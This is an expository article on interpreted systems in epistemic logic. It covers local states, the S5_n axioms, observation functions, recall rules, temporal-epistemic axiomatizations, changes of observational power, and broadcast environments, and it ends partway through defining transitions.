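# Private states and observation functions in interpreted systems

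## Interpreted systems and knowledge defined by local states

An interpreted system is a mathematical model of what each member of a group knows. These members, called agents, can be people, robots, processors in a network or even wires. The model contains every situation the group and its surroundings could be in, along with the information each agent would have in each situation. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with the agent's information. Computer scientists use these models to design and check systems in which no agent can observe everything, and economists and philosophers use similar models.

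What an agent knows in an interpreted system depends on how the modeller describes its information. One approach divides the state of the world into private parts, each visible to only one agent, and a record of actions that everyone sees. Each agent also has an observation function, a rule for what it perceives in each state. In *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan (2000) studied groups of such agents that start out ignorant of one another's private states and communicate only by broadcast. This approach rests on a general definition of knowledge that needs only the notion of a local state.

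### States, runs and points

In a system of n agents, each agent i is at any moment in a *local state*, which contains all the information the agent has. A local state can be just the values of a few variables, or it can include a record of every message the agent has received. Everything apart from the agents makes up the *environment*, whose state might include messages in transit or the undealt cards in a game. A *global state* is a tuple (l_e, l_1, …, l_n), where l_e is the environment's state and l_i is agent i's local state.

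If L_e is the set of possible environment states and L_i the set of agent i's possible local states, the global states of a system form a subset of L_e × L_1 × … × L_n. Often some combinations are missing because they cannot occur. Lomuscio and colleagues point out that when two players draw their hands from one deck, no global state has the ace of spades in both hands.

A *run* r is one complete history of the system, a function that assigns a global state r(m) to each time m = 0, 1, 2, and so on. A *point* (r, m) is a run together with a time, and r_i(m) is agent i's local state at that point. The set R contains all possible runs, and a *valuation* π specifies which atomic propositions, such as "the bit is 0" or "the message has arrived", are true at each point. The pair (R, π) is the *interpreted system*. More complex formulas combine atomic propositions using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or),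 → (if … then) and a knowledge operator K_i for each agent i.

Two points are *indistinguishable* to agent i if i has the same local state at both. Knowledge is truth at all the points the agent cannot tell apart from the present one:

K_i φ is true at (r, m) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) with r′_i(m′) = r_i(m).

K_i φ means "agent i knows φ". M_i φ, short for ¬K_i ¬φ, means "agent i considers φ possible" and is true when φ holds at one or more of the indistinguishable points. When time is irrelevant, one can apply the same definition to a set of global states without runs.

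### An example with four global states

Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, works through a standard problem from distributed computing. A sender S sends one bit to a receiver R over a channel that may lose messages but never alters them, and keeps sending it until an acknowledgement arrives. Without the acknowledgements, the system has four global states (the environment has only one state here and can be ignored). Let p stand for "the bit is 0" and q for "the receiver has the bit".

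| Global state | Sender's local state | Receiver's local state | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0 | nothing yet | true | false |
| g2 | 0 | 0 | true | true |
| g3 | 1 | nothing yet | false | false |
| g4 | 1 | 1 | false | true |

Suppose the actual state is g2, where the bit is 0 and has arrived. The receiver's local state is 0, which occurs only in g2, and p is true in g2. So K_R p is true, meaning the receiver knows that the bit is 0.

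In g2 the receiver knows the bit, but the sender does not know that the receiver knows it, so K_S K_R p is false. The sender's local state is 0 in both g1 and g2, so K_S K_R p requires K_R p to be true in both. K_R p is false in g1 because the receiver has nothing yet and cannot distinguish g1 from g3, where p is false.

Acknowledgements fix this by giving the sender another local state, "0, acknowledged", which occurs only when the receiver has the bit, so K_S K_R p is true in that state. But Sergot notes that K_R K_S K_R p is still false, because the receiver cannot tell whether its acknowledgement arrived.

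The answers also depend on which global states the modeller includes. If the channel never lost messages and delivered them instantly, the model would not include g1 and g3. The sender in g2 would then know that the receiver knows the bit, even though the sender's local state would be the same.

### Knowledge as the modeller ascribes it

A processor can "know" p in this sense without having p stored in its memory. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call the notion external, meaning that the designer uses it to reason about the system and the process itself cannot answer questions based on it. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, add that the agent need not be aware of its knowledge or compute anything to obtain it.

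The idealisation is strong. An agent whose local state contains a large number knows that number's prime factors, because they are the same at every point where the agent has that local state. This suits some purposes. Sergot observes that in cryptography the question is often whether an agent has enough information to decode a message in principle, whether or not it has actually done so. The idealisation is poorly suited to modelling what an agent can do with limited computing power, and Halpern and Moses concede that knowledge must then depend on that power too.

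### The axioms of S5_n

Indistinguishability is an equivalence relation. Every point has the same local state as itself (reflexivity); if x has the same local state as y, then y has the same local state as x (symmetry); and if x has the same local state as y, and y has the same local state as z, then x has the same local state as z (transitivity). The laws of S5_n, the standard logic of knowledge for n agents, follow from these properties. S5_n has the tautologies of propositional logic and four axioms that hold for every agent i.

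| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | K_i(φ → ψ) → (K_i φ → K_i ψ) | An agent knows whatever follows from what it knows |
| T | K_i φ → φ | An agent knows only truths |
| 4 | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | If an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it |
| 5 | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | If an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not |

Axiom K would hold for any relation between points, because if φ → ψ and φ are true at all the points that agent i cannot rule out, then so is ψ. Axiom T needs the relation to be reflexive, which means that the present point is one of those at which φ must be true.

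For axiom 4, positive introspection, suppose K_i φ is true at x. Take any y indistinguishable from x, and any z indistinguishable from y. By transitivity z is indistinguishable from x, so φ is true at z. Since z could be any such point, K_i φ is true at y, and since y could be any such point, K_i K_i φ is true at x.

For axiom 5, negative introspection, suppose K_i φ is false at x. Then φ is false at some z indistinguishable from x. By symmetry and transitivity, every y indistinguishable from x is also indistinguishable from z, so K_i φ is false at every such y. Therefore K_i ¬K_i φ is true at x.

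The logic also has two rules of inference. Modus ponens derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. Necessitation derives K_i φ from φ, but only when φ is a theorem, because agents do not know every true fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) notes that axiom 4 is redundant, since it follows from K, T and 5, and that authors often keep it for clarity.

S5_n is sound and complete for interpreted systems in general, meaning that its theorems are exactly the formulas that hold at every point of every such system. Narrower classes of systems can obey further laws. Even S5_n slightly constrains how one agent's knowledge relates to another's. For example, K_i φ → M_j φ is a theorem because if agent i knows φ, then φ is true, so no agent j can know ¬φ.

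Philosophers have objected to several of these axioms as an account of human knowledge, most of all to negative introspection (axiom 5). A father may be certain that his son does not take drugs when the son does. The father does not know that his son is drug-free, because it is false, so by axiom 5 he should know that he does not know it. Yet he is convinced that he does. A similar difficulty arises for a person who has never thought of a proposition, since that person can hardly know that they do not know it. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, report that researchers who reject axiom 5 but keep the rest have tended to use S4_n, a weaker logic without it.

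The usual reply is that K_i measures available information. Whether a local state rules out the possibility that φ is false depends on that state alone, so if the state leaves φ unsettled, anyone who has the information in it also has the information that φ is unsettled. The father's conviction is a matter of belief, which this definition does not cover. In effect, the reply accepts the objection for human knowledge and limits the axiom to its use in computer science and economics. Fagin and colleagues similarly hold that there is no single true notion of knowledge and that the right one depends on the application.

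### Validity in one model and under every valuation

A formula is valid in an interpreted system if it is true at every point. In the example, q → (K_R p ∨ K_R ¬p) is valid because the receiver knows the bit's value whenever it has the bit. But this depends on what p and q stand for. If the four global states and the local states stay the same but q is true in all four, the formula fails in g1, where the receiver does not know whether p.

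Lomuscio and colleagues therefore distinguish validity in one model from the stricter notion of validity on a system of global states, which requires the formula to be true at every global state under every valuation. Every theorem of S5_n, including K_R p → p, is valid on every system of global states.

The distinction matters in proofs because substituting other formulas for atomic propositions preserves validity under every valuation but may not preserve validity in a single model. In the example, replacing q with a tautology makes the formula false in g1. Finding the logic of a class of systems therefore requires considering validity under every valuation, whereas checking a particular protocol requires only validity in one model.

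### Group knowledge and i-local formulas

A group G has *distributed knowledge* of φ, written D_G φ, if its members could work out φ by pooling their information. Formally, D_G φ holds at a point if φ is true at every point that no member of G can distinguish from it. In g1 the sender knows that the bit is 0 but not whether it has arrived, and the receiver knows that nothing has arrived but not what the bit is. Only g1 fits both local states, so S and R have distributed knowledge of p ∧ ¬q, which neither knows alone.

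At the other extreme, φ is *common knowledge* in G, written C_G φ, when everyone in G knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Equivalently, φ is true at every point reachable from the present one by a finite chain of steps, each joining two points that some member of G cannot distinguish. In the example, the sender cannot distinguish g2 from g1, the receiver cannot distinguish g1 from g3, and the sender cannot distinguish g3 from g4. This chain links all four states, so only what is true in all four is common knowledge. The value of the bit is therefore never common knowledge, even after the receiver has learned it. Both D_G and C_G obey the S5 axioms, since each of them also comes from an equivalence relation.

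An *i-local formula* is a Boolean combination of formulas that begin with K_i, such as K_S p ∧ ¬K_S K_R p for the sender. Its truth depends only on agent i's local state, so it has the same truth value at any two points that i cannot distinguish. An i-local formula φ is therefore equivalent to K_i φ, so agents are never wrong or in doubt about their own knowledge. Whether a formula is i-local depends on its form. In the example, p is not S-local even though its truth depends only on the sender's local state, because under another valuation it could depend on something else.

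### What to put in a local state

The idea that an agent knows whatever is true in all the possibilities compatible with its information goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Halpern and Moses brought it to distributed computing in a 1984 conference paper, followed by a journal version in 1990. They used it to explain why two generals whose messengers may be captured can never guarantee a simultaneous attack. Such an attack requires common knowledge that it is happening, and where messages may always fail to arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been so anyway. The 1995 textbook by Fagin and colleagues set out the framework, which is still in use. In *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, van der Meyden (2025) uses its global states, runs and points to find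 the earliest time at which processors, some of them faulty, can decide simultaneously.

None of this determines what a local state should contain, which Halpern and Moses treat as a separate choice. In their version, each processor has a history consisting of its initial state and the messages it has sent and received. The modeller picks a "view" that may depend only on this history. Two points are indistinguishable to a processor when its view is the same at both.

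A processor's view can be its whole history, which distinguishes points as finely as possible. It can also be the processor's current internal state, in which case the processor may forget, or just the position of its program counter. The coarsest view is the same at every point. With this view, each processor still knows every fact that is true throughout the system, and the group has common knowledge of these facts.

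The choice of view depends on the purpose. If processors cannot perform a task with the knowledge that whole histories give them, they cannot perform it at all, so whole histories suit proofs of impossibility. If a much poorer view is enough for the task, that may suggest an efficient protocol. Before applying the definition of K_i, the modeller has to decide what each agent perceives and how much of it the agent keeps.

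## Observation functions and what agents remember

The environments that Ron van der Meyden introduced in the 1990s separate these two decisions. An environment specifies how a system can change and what each agent perceives in each state. A separate recall rule determines an agent's local state from everything it has perceived so far. One environment can therefore produce several interpreted systems that have the same events and perceptions but differ in how much the agents know.

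### The components of an environment

Agents 1 to n are the ones whose knowledge is of interest. Agent 0 stands for everything else that can act, such as a channel that delivers or loses messages. Each agent i has a non-empty set ACT_i of actions, and a joint action j = (a_0, a_1, …, a_n) contains one action for each agent. In the version that Lomuscio and colleagues use, an environment is a tuple E = ⟨S, I, P_0, τ, O, V⟩. The right-hand column below applies the definition to the sender and receiver from the previous section.

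| Component | Definition | Sender and receiver |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of states | g1, g2, g3 and g4 |
| I | The states in which a run can start | g1 and g3, where the receiver has nothing yet |
| P_0 | The environment's protocol, which maps each state to the set of actions agent 0 may perform there | In every state, the channel may deliver or lose a message |
| τ | A function that maps each joint action j to a function τ(j) from states to states | If the sender sends and the channel delivers, g1 becomes g2 and g3 becomes g4; otherwise nothing changes |
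| O | An observation function O_i for each agent i from 1 to n | The sender perceives the bit; the receiver perceives the bit if it has arrived and "nothing yet" if not |
| V | The valuation, which gives each atomic proposition a truth value in each state | p is true in g1 and g2, and q in g2 and g4 |

The state s and the joint action j determine the next state, τ(j)(s). All uncertainty about what happens next therefore comes from the choice of actions, including those of agent 0. This is why the lossy channel is modeled as an agent that chooses between delivering and losing.

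A state in S describes the whole system at one moment but does not list the agents' local states, which depend on the recall rule. After choosing a rule, the modeller computes each agent's local state l_i from that agent's observations. The tuple (s, l_1, …, l_n) is then a global state as defined earlier.

A trace of E is a finite sequence of states s_0 … s_m that starts in I, where each later state follows from the one before by a joint action that P_0 permits. A run is an infinite sequence of the same kind. Traces are enough for studying knowledge alone, but formulas about the future need runs. Some versions of the definition leave out actions and list which states can follow which. The two main examples below use this form.

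### What an observation function can express

An observation function O_i maps each state in S to exactly one observation from some set of possible observations. The observation can depend only on the present state, not on the time, how the system reached that state, or chance.

The general definition places no other constraints on O_i. It can give a different observation in every state, so that agent i sees everything, or the same observation in every state, so that agent i sees nothing. Different agents' observation functions need not be related. In many applications, a state is an assignment of values to variables, and O_i returns the values of the variables that agent i can see. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) uses observations of this kind to analyse anonymous broadcast.

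An observation depends only on the present state, but the modeller decides what a state contains. In *MCK*, Gammie and van der Meyden describe a robot that moves along positions 0 to 7 and has a noisy sensor. The state includes the sensor's reading, which at each step becomes the true position, one less or one more. The robot observes only this reading, so the randomness is in the transitions and the observation function is exact. Similarly, an agent can observe the time or the previous action if the state includes it.

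An observation function O_i divides S into groups of states that look the same to agent i. Only this grouping matters for knowledge, not the names of the observations. Suppose f renames the observations, giving different observations different names. Then f(O_i(s)) = f(O_i(t)) exactly when O_i(s) = O_i(t), and two sequences of observations are equal after the renaming exactly when they were equal before it, so the agent can distinguish the same points. Conversely, any division of S into groups comes from an observation function, since O_i(s) can be the group that contains s.

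Naming an observation "red" thus does not by itself let an agent know that the light is red. The agent knows this only if the light is red in every state that gives the agent this observation. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis* (2016) calls a proposition local to agent i if it has the same truth value in any two states that give i the same observation. The agent can always determine the value of such a proposition from its current observation. Whether a proposition is local depends on the valuation, whereas the i-local formulas of the previous section are defined by their form.

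### Protocols and the agent's own actions

Protocols restrict what agents 1 to n do. A protocol P_i maps each local state of agent i to a non-empty set of actions that the agent may perform next. Van der Meyden and Vardi (2013), in *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, justify using local states by saying that an agent's choices should depend only on the information it has obtained.

An agent's protocol must allow the same actions at any two points where the agent has the same local state. If the protocol could depend directly on the state s, the robot could halt exactly when it reached its goal, even if its sensor readings left its position uncertain. It would then be acting on information it doesn't have in the model. The environment's protocol P_0 can depend on s because agent 0 usually stands for physical processes, which need no information to behave as they do.

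The environment and the agents' protocols together determine which runs are possible. An agent knows a fact if it is true at every point of these runs that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one, so agents know whatever follows from the environment and the protocols. As Lomuscio and colleagues note, this amounts to assuming that both are common knowledge. Changing an agent's protocol can therefore change what the agents know even if they make the same observations.

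An agent's local state records its observations, which do not automatically include its own actions. Van der Meyden and Vardi give the example of a switch with a faulty light. The light is always off when the switch is off, but it can also be off when the switch is on. The agent can toggle the switch or do nothing, and it observes only the light.

Suppose the switch always starts off, the protocol allows either action, and the light is still off after the agent's first move. The agent has then observed "off, off" whether or not it toggled the switch, so it does not know the switch's position, even though this depends only on what it has just done. If the protocol had required the agent to toggle first, the same observations would have been enough for it to know that the switch was on, because it would have toggled the switch in every run.

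An agent that remembers all its observations and has a deterministic protocol, with one permitted action for each local state, always knows what it has done. Its present local state determines its earlier ones, and these determine its actions. In other cases, for the agent to know its past actions, the modeller has to store each action in the next state and include it in the observation, as broadcast environments do for public actions.

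### Four recall rules

Huang and van der Meyden define four recall rules in *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*. The table gives agent i's local state at time m in a run s_0, s_1, s_2, and so on. The last column shows the result at time 6 for an agent that has observed x, x, y, y, x, x, x.

| Recall rule | Local state at time m | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | O_i(s_m) | x |
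| Latest observation plus clock | (m, O_i(s_m)) | (6, x) |
| Synchronous perfect recall | O_i(s_0) O_i(s_1) … O_i(s_m) | xxyyxxx |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | The same sequence, with consecutive repetitions merged | xyx |

With synchronous perfect recall, the agent always knows the time because it can count its observations. With asynchronous perfect recall, it remembers the order of its observations but not how long each lasted, and it notices that time has passed only when its observation changes.

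Two small examples distinguish all four rules. In the first, a light is red or green at time 0 and then goes dark forever. The environment has four states: red, green, dark after red and dark after green. The agent observes the light's colour at time 0 and "dark" in both dark states. The proposition p is true only in "dark after red".

Suppose the light was red. If the agent's local state at time 1 is only its latest observation, "dark", it cannot rule out that the light was green, so it does not know p. Adding a clock to the local state does not change this, because the light is dark at time 1 in both runs. With either form of perfect recall, the local state is "red, dark", which occurs only if the light was red, so the agent knows p.

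In the second example, there is only one run, and the agent watches a screen that is always blank. The proposition q is false at times 0 and 1 and true from time 2 onwards. An agent with only its latest observation has the same local state at every time, so it never knows q. The same is true under asynchronous perfect recall, because repeated blanks merge into a single blank. With a clock or synchronous perfect recall, the agent knows at time 2 that it is time 2, and therefore knows q.

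| Recall rule | Knows p at time 1 after red | Knows q at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | No | No |
| Latest observation plus clock | No | Yes |
| Synchronous perfect recall | Yes | Yes |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | Yes | No |

The result for q depends on there being no other runs. If q became true at time 2 in some runs and at time 5 in others, and the screen stayed blank in all of them, an agent with a clock would not know q until time 5.

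Synchronous perfect recall makes the finest distinctions of the four rules, and the latest observation alone makes the coarsest. A finer rule never removes knowledge of a plain fact such as p, because it adds no new possibilities in which p could be false. But it can remove an agent's knowledge that it does not know p. In the dark after red, an agent with only its latest observation knows that it does not know p, while an agent with perfect recall lacks this knowledge because it does know p.

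Some knowledge requires both memory and a sense of time. *Dynamics of Common Knowledge*, a set of lecture slides by van der Meyden, describes a sender that can send one message, which arrives either immediately or one second later. The sender perceives whether it has sent the message, and the receiver perceives whether it has arrived. With synchronous perfect recall, the sender knows one second after sending the message that it has arrived. With only a clock, the sender does not remember when it sent the message. With asynchronous perfect recall, it remembers sending the message but not how long ago. In the last two cases, the sender never knows that the message has arrived.

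The same example shows how knowledge about knowledge can grow without further communication. Suppose the message arrives immediately, at time 1. At time 2 the receiver knows that the sender knows that it has arrived. At time 3 the receiver knows that the sender knows that the receiver knows that the sender knows that it has arrived, and each further second adds another layer of "the receiver knows that the sender knows". The arrival never becomes common knowledge, because at every time a chain of indistinguishable traces leads back to one in which the sender has not yet sent anything.

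The choice of rule can also change how a design is judged. Gammie and van der Meyden's robot starts at position 0, moves forward one position per step, and should stop in the goal region, positions 2 to 4. Its protocol is to halt when the sensor reads 3 or more. They used their model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true in a given system, to check whether the sensor reads at least 3 exactly when the robot knows it is in the goal region. If the robot's knowledge comes only from its latest reading, this is always true, so the protocol makes the best possible use of the reading.

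With synchronous perfect recall, the formula is false at step 2. The robot has moved forward twice, so it can work out that it is at position 2 even if the sensor reads 1. In a variant of the model where the robot can also stay where it is at any step, the formula is true at step 2 but still false at step 3. By then the robot may have halted after a reading of 3 and still remember that reading when the sensor shows 2.

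Merging repeated observations is one way to model an agent that cannot count steps, but there are others. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) assume that every step gives each agent an observation, which may be empty, and mention an alternative in which agents notice only the non-empty ones. Under that alternative, an agent would remember two identical non-empty observations in a row as two, whereas merging would turn them into one. In *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025), the agents are threads, parts of a program that run side by side. A thread's history gets a new entry whenever the thread itself takes a step, so the thread can count its own steps but not those of other threads.

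Modellers can also put memory into the state. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) obtains synchronous perfect recall from the clock rule by adding "history" variables, which store an agent's past observations. Remembering the latest observation is then enough, because it contains all the earlier ones. History variables also allow an agent to remember some things and forget others, which none of the four rules does by itself.

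### Keeping knowledge from one step to the next

Write Xφ for "φ is true at the next step". If an agent knows that φ will be true at the next step, one might expect it to know φ when that step comes:

K_i Xφ → X K_i φ.

Under synchronous perfect recall, the formula K_i Xφ → X K_i φ is valid. Suppose K_i Xφ is true at (r, m), and let (r′, m′) be any point that agent i cannot distinguish from (r, m + 1). The two observation sequences are equal, so they have the same length and m′ = m + 1. Removing the last observation from each leaves two equal sequences, so i cannot distinguish (r′, m) from (r, m). Since i knows Xφ at (r, m), Xφ is true at (r′, m), so φ is true at (r′, m + 1). This holds for every point that i considers possible at (r, m + 1), so K_i φ is true at (r, m + 1) and X K_i φ is true at (r, m).

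The formula fails for an agent with only its latest observation, as in the example of the red or green light. At time 0 the agent sees red. This observation occurs only in the red state, which is always followed by "dark after red", so the agent knows p will be true at the next step. At time 1 it sees only darkness and does not know p, even if it also has a clock.

Perfect recall without synchrony is not enough either. In the blank-screen example, let u be a proposition that is false at time 0 and true at all later times. Under asynchronous perfect recall, the agent cannot distinguish any two times. Whatever the time is, u will be true at the next step, so the agent knows Xu. But at time 1 the agent does not know u, because it cannot tell that the step has taken place and still considers it possible that the time is 0.

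The converse, X K_i φ → K_i Xφ, would mean that agents never learn anything from their next observation. It fails under synchronous perfect recall if the light example includes a moment before the light comes on. When the light turns red, the agent knows it is red, but just before that the agent did not know which colour was coming.

### Axioms linking knowledge and time

In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi worked out which axioms of this kind are needed under different assumptions. Their language has the operators K_i, X and U. The formula φ U ψ means that ψ is true now or later and φ is true at every moment until then, and □φ means that φ is true now and at all later times. They consider four properties of systems.

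- *Perfect recall*: if an agent cannot distinguish two points, it has gone through the same sequence of local states on the way to both, ignoring consecutive repetitions.
- *No learning*: if an agent cannot distinguish two points, it will go through the same sequence of local states from both onwards, again ignoring repetitions. A blindfolded player who follows a fixed plan is an example.
- *Synchrony*: agents always know the time, so points at different times are never indistinguishable.
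- *Unique initial state*: all runs start in the same global state.

Perfect recall and synchrony are properties of interpreted systems, however the modeller constructs the local states. The synchronous perfect recall rule guarantees both. Asynchronous perfect recall guarantees only perfect recall, the clock rule guarantees only synchrony, and the latest-observation rule guarantees neither.

Halpern and colleagues start with S5_n and standard axioms for X and U. The table lists what they add to get a sound and complete logic for each class of systems.

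| Property of the systems | Axioms to add |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Synchrony | None |
| Perfect recall | K_i φ ∧ X(K_i ψ ∧ ¬K_i χ) → M_i(K_i φ U (K_i ψ U ¬χ)) |
| Perfect recall and synchrony | K_i Xφ → X K_i φ |
| No learning | (K_i φ U K_i ψ) → K_i(K_i φ U K_i ψ) |
| No learning and synchrony | X K_i φ → K_i Xφ |
| Perfect recall, no learning and synchrony | K_i Xφ → X K_i φ and X K_i φ → K_i Xφ |

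The long axiom for perfect recall concerns a single step in time. Suppose the agent knows φ now, and at the next step knows ψ but not χ. At that next step, it considers some point possible where χ is false. Since the agent has perfect recall, the run through that point must earlier have passed through a point that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. Between these two points, the agent first knows φ and then knows ψ, until χ is false. The agent therefore already considers such a future possible now, as the right-hand side of the axiom states.

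Fagin and colleagues conjectured in an early draft of their textbook that a simpler axiom, K_i □φ → □K_i φ, would be enough. Under this axiom, an agent who knows that something will always be true will always know that it is true. The axiom is valid under perfect recall, but van der Meyden showed in 1994 that some valid formulas do not follow from it. The blank-screen example is consistent with the axiom because u is still false at time 0, so the agent does not know □u then.

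Synchrony alone requires no new axiom, because every formula of this language that is valid in all synchronous systems is also valid in all systems. A clock can make K_i q true in a particular model, as it did earlier, without making any new formula valid in all synchronous systems. Halpern and colleagues stress that their results depend on the language, and that synchrony might require new axioms if the language could also refer to the past.

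Requiring a unique initial state makes no new formulas valid, either by itself or together with perfect recall, but it matters when agents do not learn. If such a system is also synchronous, all agents always know exactly the same things, so K_i φ ↔ K_j φ becomes valid. Without synchrony, and with at least two agents, no computer program can list a complete set of axioms. Such a program is also impossible for systems with perfect recall, with or without synchrony, if the language includes common knowledge and there are at least two agents.

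### Recall rules and view functions

A view, as Halpern and Moses define it, can be any function of the processor's history, such as the last three messages or every second one. This gives the modeller more freedom than a recall rule, which specifies exactly how to form the local state from the observations.

A history also differs from a sequence of observations in that it includes the messages the processor has sent. A processor that keeps its whole history therefore knows what it has sent, even if its protocol is nondeterministic. In an environment, as the faulty light showed, the observation function has to provide this information.

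Another difference is that a history includes clock readings only if the processor has a clock. Without one, a processor can have the same history at two different times. Its view must then be the same at both, so "latest observation plus clock" would not be a permissible view. Without a clock, keeping the whole history is closer to asynchronous perfect recall, except that two identical messages count as two events.

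In both frameworks, an agent with perfect recall can still lose knowledge, because facts can stop being true. Halpern and Moses give the example of a processor that knows at 3 o'clock that its clock shows 3. At 4 o'clock it no longer knows this, because the clock no longer shows 3, but if its view is its whole history, it knows that it used to know it.

### When an agent's way of observing changes

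In all of these models, each agent has one observation function for the whole run. This does not directly fit a user who gains access to hidden data or a machine that loses a sensor. Barrière, Maubert and colleagues (2019) therefore added an operator Δ^o to the logic in *Reasoning about Changes of Observational Power in Logics of Knowledge and Time*. Δ^o φ means that φ is true once the agent has switched to observation power o. Each observation power is an equivalence relation ∼_o on states, where s ∼_o t means that an agent with power o cannot tell s from t. This is the same as an observation function without the names of the observations.

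Under synchronous perfect recall, an agent's knowledge depends on how it saw each earlier state. An *observation record* lists every change in the agent's observational power and when it occurred. Given this record, the agent cannot distinguish two histories if they have the same length and if, at each time, their states look the same under every power the agent used at that time. An agent that switches from o1 to o2 uses both powers at that moment, so it combines what it could distinguish under o1 with what it can distinguish under o2.

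In their security example, a system starts in s0 and can follow one of three histories: s0 s1 s4, s0 s2 s5 or s0 s3 s6. A secret p is true only in s5. Users can have clearance level o1 or o2. A user with o1 throughout cannot distinguish the second history from the first, and a user with o2 throughout cannot distinguish it from the third, so neither level alone reveals the secret.

Now suppose the system follows the second history and the user starts with o1 but switches to o2 at the end. Under o1 the user could tell that the system was in s1 or s2, which rules out the third history. Under o2 the user can tell s5 from s4, which rules out the first. The user therefore knows p. A designer who checked each level separately would miss this leak. The leak depends on memory, because a user who did not remember the earlier observation could not rule out s6.

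For a single agent, one can calculate this without storing the whole history, by keeping only the current state, the current power and the set of states that the agent considers possible. When the system moves to a new state, the new set consists of all successors of states in the old set that look the same as the new state. When the agent switches power, the set loses the states that look different from the current one under the new power. In the example, the set is {s1, s2} at time 1 and {s4, s5} at time 2, and it shrinks to {s5} after the switch. Barrière, Maubert and colleagues (2018) remark in *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* that agents without memory are easier still, because one only needs to track each agent's current power.

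With several agents, Barrière and colleagues require every change of observational power to be public. If agent a switched without agent b noticing, b could have false beliefs about what a knows, which would violate axiom T, that agents know only truths. A modeller can still represent a secret switch by making a's power part of the state and hiding it from b. Agent b is then uncertain whether a has switched, but has no false beliefs about it.

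The operator Δ^o makes the logic more expressive once there are two observation powers. The proof for one agent uses the security example and a variant in which o2 does not separate s4 from s5. If the agent starts with o1, formulas without Δ^o cannot refer to o2, so they have the same truth values in both systems. A formula expressing that the agent could come to know p by switching to o2 is true only in the original.

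The authors can still return to a fixed way of observing by enlarging the set of states. They make one copy of the system for each observation power and represent a switch as a move from one copy to another. The agent always knows which copy it is in, and within each copy it distinguishes states according to that copy's power. Translating the formulas to match preserves their truth. For a single agent, the running time of the resulting procedure grows exponentially with the number of observation powers, while that of the authors' direct method grows only linearly.

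## Dividing the state into private states and public actions

The environments described so far allow any observation functions. Lomuscio and colleagues study a narrower class, which they call *broadcast environments*, where each piece of information is visible to everyone, to exactly one agent or to nobody. The shared information consists entirely of actions, so an agent can inform another only by doing something that everyone sees. The model suits processors attached to a shared bus, programs that write to a common blackboard, people talking face to face, and games such as Battleships, Stratego and bridge.

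A broadcast environment is an environment ⟨S, I, P_0, τ, O, V⟩ that satisfies six assumptions, about its actions, states, initial states, observations, transitions and protocol. One example is a reduced version of a card game from the same paper. Two players each have a deck of three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player holds two cards from their deck and cannot see the other's hand. The players then each play one card face up at the same time.

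### Actions, states and initial states

Every agent i, including agent 0, has two kinds of action: *external actions*, which make up the set A_i, and *internal actions*, which make up B_i. At each step the agent performs a pair a·b, with a from A_i and b from B_i. All agents observe the external part a, while the internal part b affects only agent i's private state. Each A_i contains a null action ε, which means doing nothing in public. In the card game, the players' external actions are ε, 1, 2 and 3, where 1 means playing card 1. The players do nothing in private, so each player's B_i contains only a null action.

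Since the agent's action set contains every pair, this assumption rules out a private step that is available only with a particular public one, such as opening a safe when doing so always rings a bell. A protocol can impose this restriction by excluding the pairs in which the agent opens the safe without ringing the bell.

A state has the form

⟨a_0, a_1, …, a_n; p_0, p_1, …, p_n⟩.

Here a_i is the external action that agent i has just performed, and p_i is agent i's *instantaneous private state*, which comes from a set S_i. For agents 1 to n, p_i is what only agent i can observe at that moment. For agent 0, p_0 is the part of the state that no agent observes.

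This form cannot represent public facts other than actions. For example, it cannot include a clock on the wall that everyone can read, although agent 0 can announce the time at each step. It also cannot represent something once and let agents 1 and 2 see it but not agent 3. If agents 1 and 2 share a password, each needs a copy in their own private state.

The state contains only the latest external actions, not the public record, which is the sequence of all joint external actions so far. An agent therefore knows about earlier actions only if its recall rule retains them, its private state stores them, or the agent can infer them from what it observes now.

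In an initial state nobody has acted yet, so every a_i is ε. This rules out a game that opens with a card face up. The modeller can instead have agent 0 turn the card over in the first step, or record the card in every player's private state.

The assumption about initial states does not restrict the private states, so the set I of initial states can be any non-empty set of states of this form. In bridge, for example, no two players can hold the same card, so the modeller leaves out the initial states in which two players do. Bridge is therefore a broadcast environment, although it fails the stronger condition of homogeneity.

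### Observations, transitions and the environment's protocol

Each of the agents 1 to n observes all the external actions and its own private state:

O_i(⟨a_0, …, a_n; p_0, …, p_n⟩) = ⟨a_0, …, a_n; p_i⟩.

The form of the state determines the observation functions, so the modeller no longer chooses them and instead decides which information to put in each private state.

The assumption rules out cases where an agent sees too much, such as a player glimpsing the other player's hand in a mirror, or too little, such as someone leaving the room and missing an announcement. Because agents see all of their own private state, a card that a player holds but has not looked at belongs in p_0 rather than in that player's private state.

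For transitions, write α for the joint external action ⟨a_0, …, a_n⟩. Each agent i has a function τ_i that takes α and the agent's internal action b_i and returns a function from S_i to S_i. When the agents perform the joint action ⟨a_0·b_0, …, a_n·b_n⟩ in a state with private states p_0, …, p_n, the next state is

⟨a_0, …, a_n; τ_0(α, b_0)(p_0), …, τ_n(α, b_n)(p_n)⟩.

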